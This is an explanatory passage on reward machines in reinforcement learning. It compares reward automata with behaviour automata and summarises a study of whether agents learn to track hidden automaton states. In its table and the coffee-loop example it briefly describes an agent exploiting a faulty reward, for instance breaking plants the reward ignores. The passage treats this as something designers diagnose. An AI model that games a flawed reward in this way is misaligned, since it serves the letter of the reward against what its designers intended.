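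### What the reward pays for and what the agent does

An automaton extracted from a network that controls an agent would describe the agent's behaviour, whereas the automata that Ada has been reading describe rewards. A reward automaton gives the reward for every sequence of labels, including sequences that the agent never produces. A behaviour automaton describes what the agent tends to do and need not mention rewards.

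Ada may need both to find out what has gone wrong:

| | The agent breaks plants | The agent avoids plants |
|---|---|---|
| Reward ignores plants | The reward is faulty and the agent exploits the fault | The reward is faulty, but the agent is not exploiting it |
| Reward requires intact plants | The reward is right and training has failed | No fault is visible |

The reward automaton distinguishes the rows, and the behaviour automaton distinguishes the columns. If Ada sees only that the agent breaks plants, she might spend weeks improving the training when the reward is at fault. If she sees only that the reward ignores plants, she can't tell whether the agent actually breaks them.

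The reward of 0.1 for every step onto the coffee cell is a similar case. The reward automaton contains the loop, and Ada can see whether the agent uses the loop by comparing this automaton with the behaviour automaton, without calculating anything.

A program can make this comparison by running both automata on the same labels, as in the product comparison of two reward machines, and listing the rewarded sequences that the agent produces. Ada still has to decide whether she wanted those sequences. In a simple office, she could watch the agent instead. A behaviour automaton is more useful when there are too many episodes to watch, but it has to record more than the latest type of action. The machines of Cho and colleagues record only that.

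### Whether the agent tracks the machine's states

A reward machine might have one state for looking for coffee and another for looking for the office once the agent has coffee, but the agent itself may not track these states. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, July 2026) tests whether agents do so when they aren't shown the machine.

Each task in the experiment had a hidden automaton that read one symbol per step. The agent chose the symbol on about half the steps, and the environment picked one at random on the others. The agent saw all the symbols but not the automaton's state, and it earned a reward of 1 if the automaton ended in an accepting state. Because Allchin knew the automaton, he could calculate the best possible success rate and compare it with the agent's.

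He then trained a simple classifier to identify the automaton's current state from the activity inside the agent's network. The score was

recovery = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If the baseline is 0.5 and the classifier is right 70 per cent of the time, recovery is 0.4. An automaton failed the test if average recovery over five training runs was below 0.5. The same kind of network could represent the states when Allchin trained it directly to do so, which means a failure came from learning by reward and not from a lack of capacity.

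The results depended on whether the task was a permutation automaton, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same state. One example tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged, so the agent has to keep count from the beginning. An automaton that tracks only the latest digit is not a permutation automaton, because a 0 leads to the same state from every state.

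Allchin tested 153 new automata:

| Type | Total | Failed the state test | Passed, but earned less than 85% of the best reward | Passed and earned at least 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

Allchin deliberately included many automata he expected to be hard, so these failure rates are not typical. The hardest group makes up only about 1 per cent of suitable automata generated at random.

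A possible explanation is that the final reward contains very little information about early choices. In the even-or-odd task, one random symbol after the agent's choice makes both outcomes equally likely. If ten steps remain and each has a 1/2 chance of being random, the probability that none is random is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. An agent that has not yet learned to respond to later symbols therefore gets almost no useful feedback on that choice. Allchin presents this as a possible mechanism, and it does not explain most of the failures among the other automata.

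The agent usually earned less reward when its automaton failed to track the state. Among the 106 automata that failed the test, the median reward was 48 per cent of the best possible, and only two reached 85 per cent. A designer would therefore usually notice that the agent was doing badly, but could not tell why from the low reward alone. On one task, the agent earned only 41 per cent of the best possible reward even though the classifier could identify the states well.

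Being able to identify a state also doesn't mean the agent uses it. On another task, Allchin altered the network's activity to represent a different state and checked whether the agent's next choice changed to match. It did in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random alterations of the same size.

Ada's coffee machine is not a permutation automaton, because the label "coffee" leads to "has coffee" from both "start" and "has coffee". None of the automata that Allchin learned from seven real business process logs were permutation automata either, and agents learned all of those tasks. Ada's agent is therefore more likely to track the state than an agent that has to keep a count. Many agents trained with reward machines also receive the machine's state as an input, so they don't have to work it out.

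Even so, Ada shouldn't predict the agent's behaviour from the reward machine alone. An agent trained without the machine's state might learn to visit one cell and then go to the office, because the coffee has always been in that cell. If somebody moved the coffee, the reward machine would still be correct, but the agent might arrive at the office without it.

### The standard that a reward designer has

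The researchers in these studies could recognise a fault because they had something to compare the automaton with. Ada may have a counterpart to some of these standards:

| Source of the automaton | Standard | Nearest counterpart for Ada |
|---|---|---|
| TLS programs | Published standards, and the expectation that nothing superfluous happens | Instructions that a customer wrote before anybody programmed the reward |
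| X11 programs | A manual, and programs by many different people | Rewards that several people wrote separately |
| Networks that recognise a language | An exact definition of the language | A complete intended machine |

The programmers of Java's library overlooked a requirement in the TLS standards, but other people had written the standards, so the requirement was still in the text. Ada both writes the reward and decides what it should be. If she reviews the automaton from memory, she is like those programmers checking their own library without the standards.

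These methods are better suited to finding extra rules than missing ones. A reward for visiting the mail three times adds states and paths to the automaton that a reviewer might investigate, as the GnuTLS flaw did, but a missing prohibition adds none.

A new task may have no settled standard. The owner of an office robot may never have considered whether it is allowed to brush against a plant, or whether a broken pot matters more than cold coffee. Someone has to decide these questions before an automaton can be right or wrong about them.
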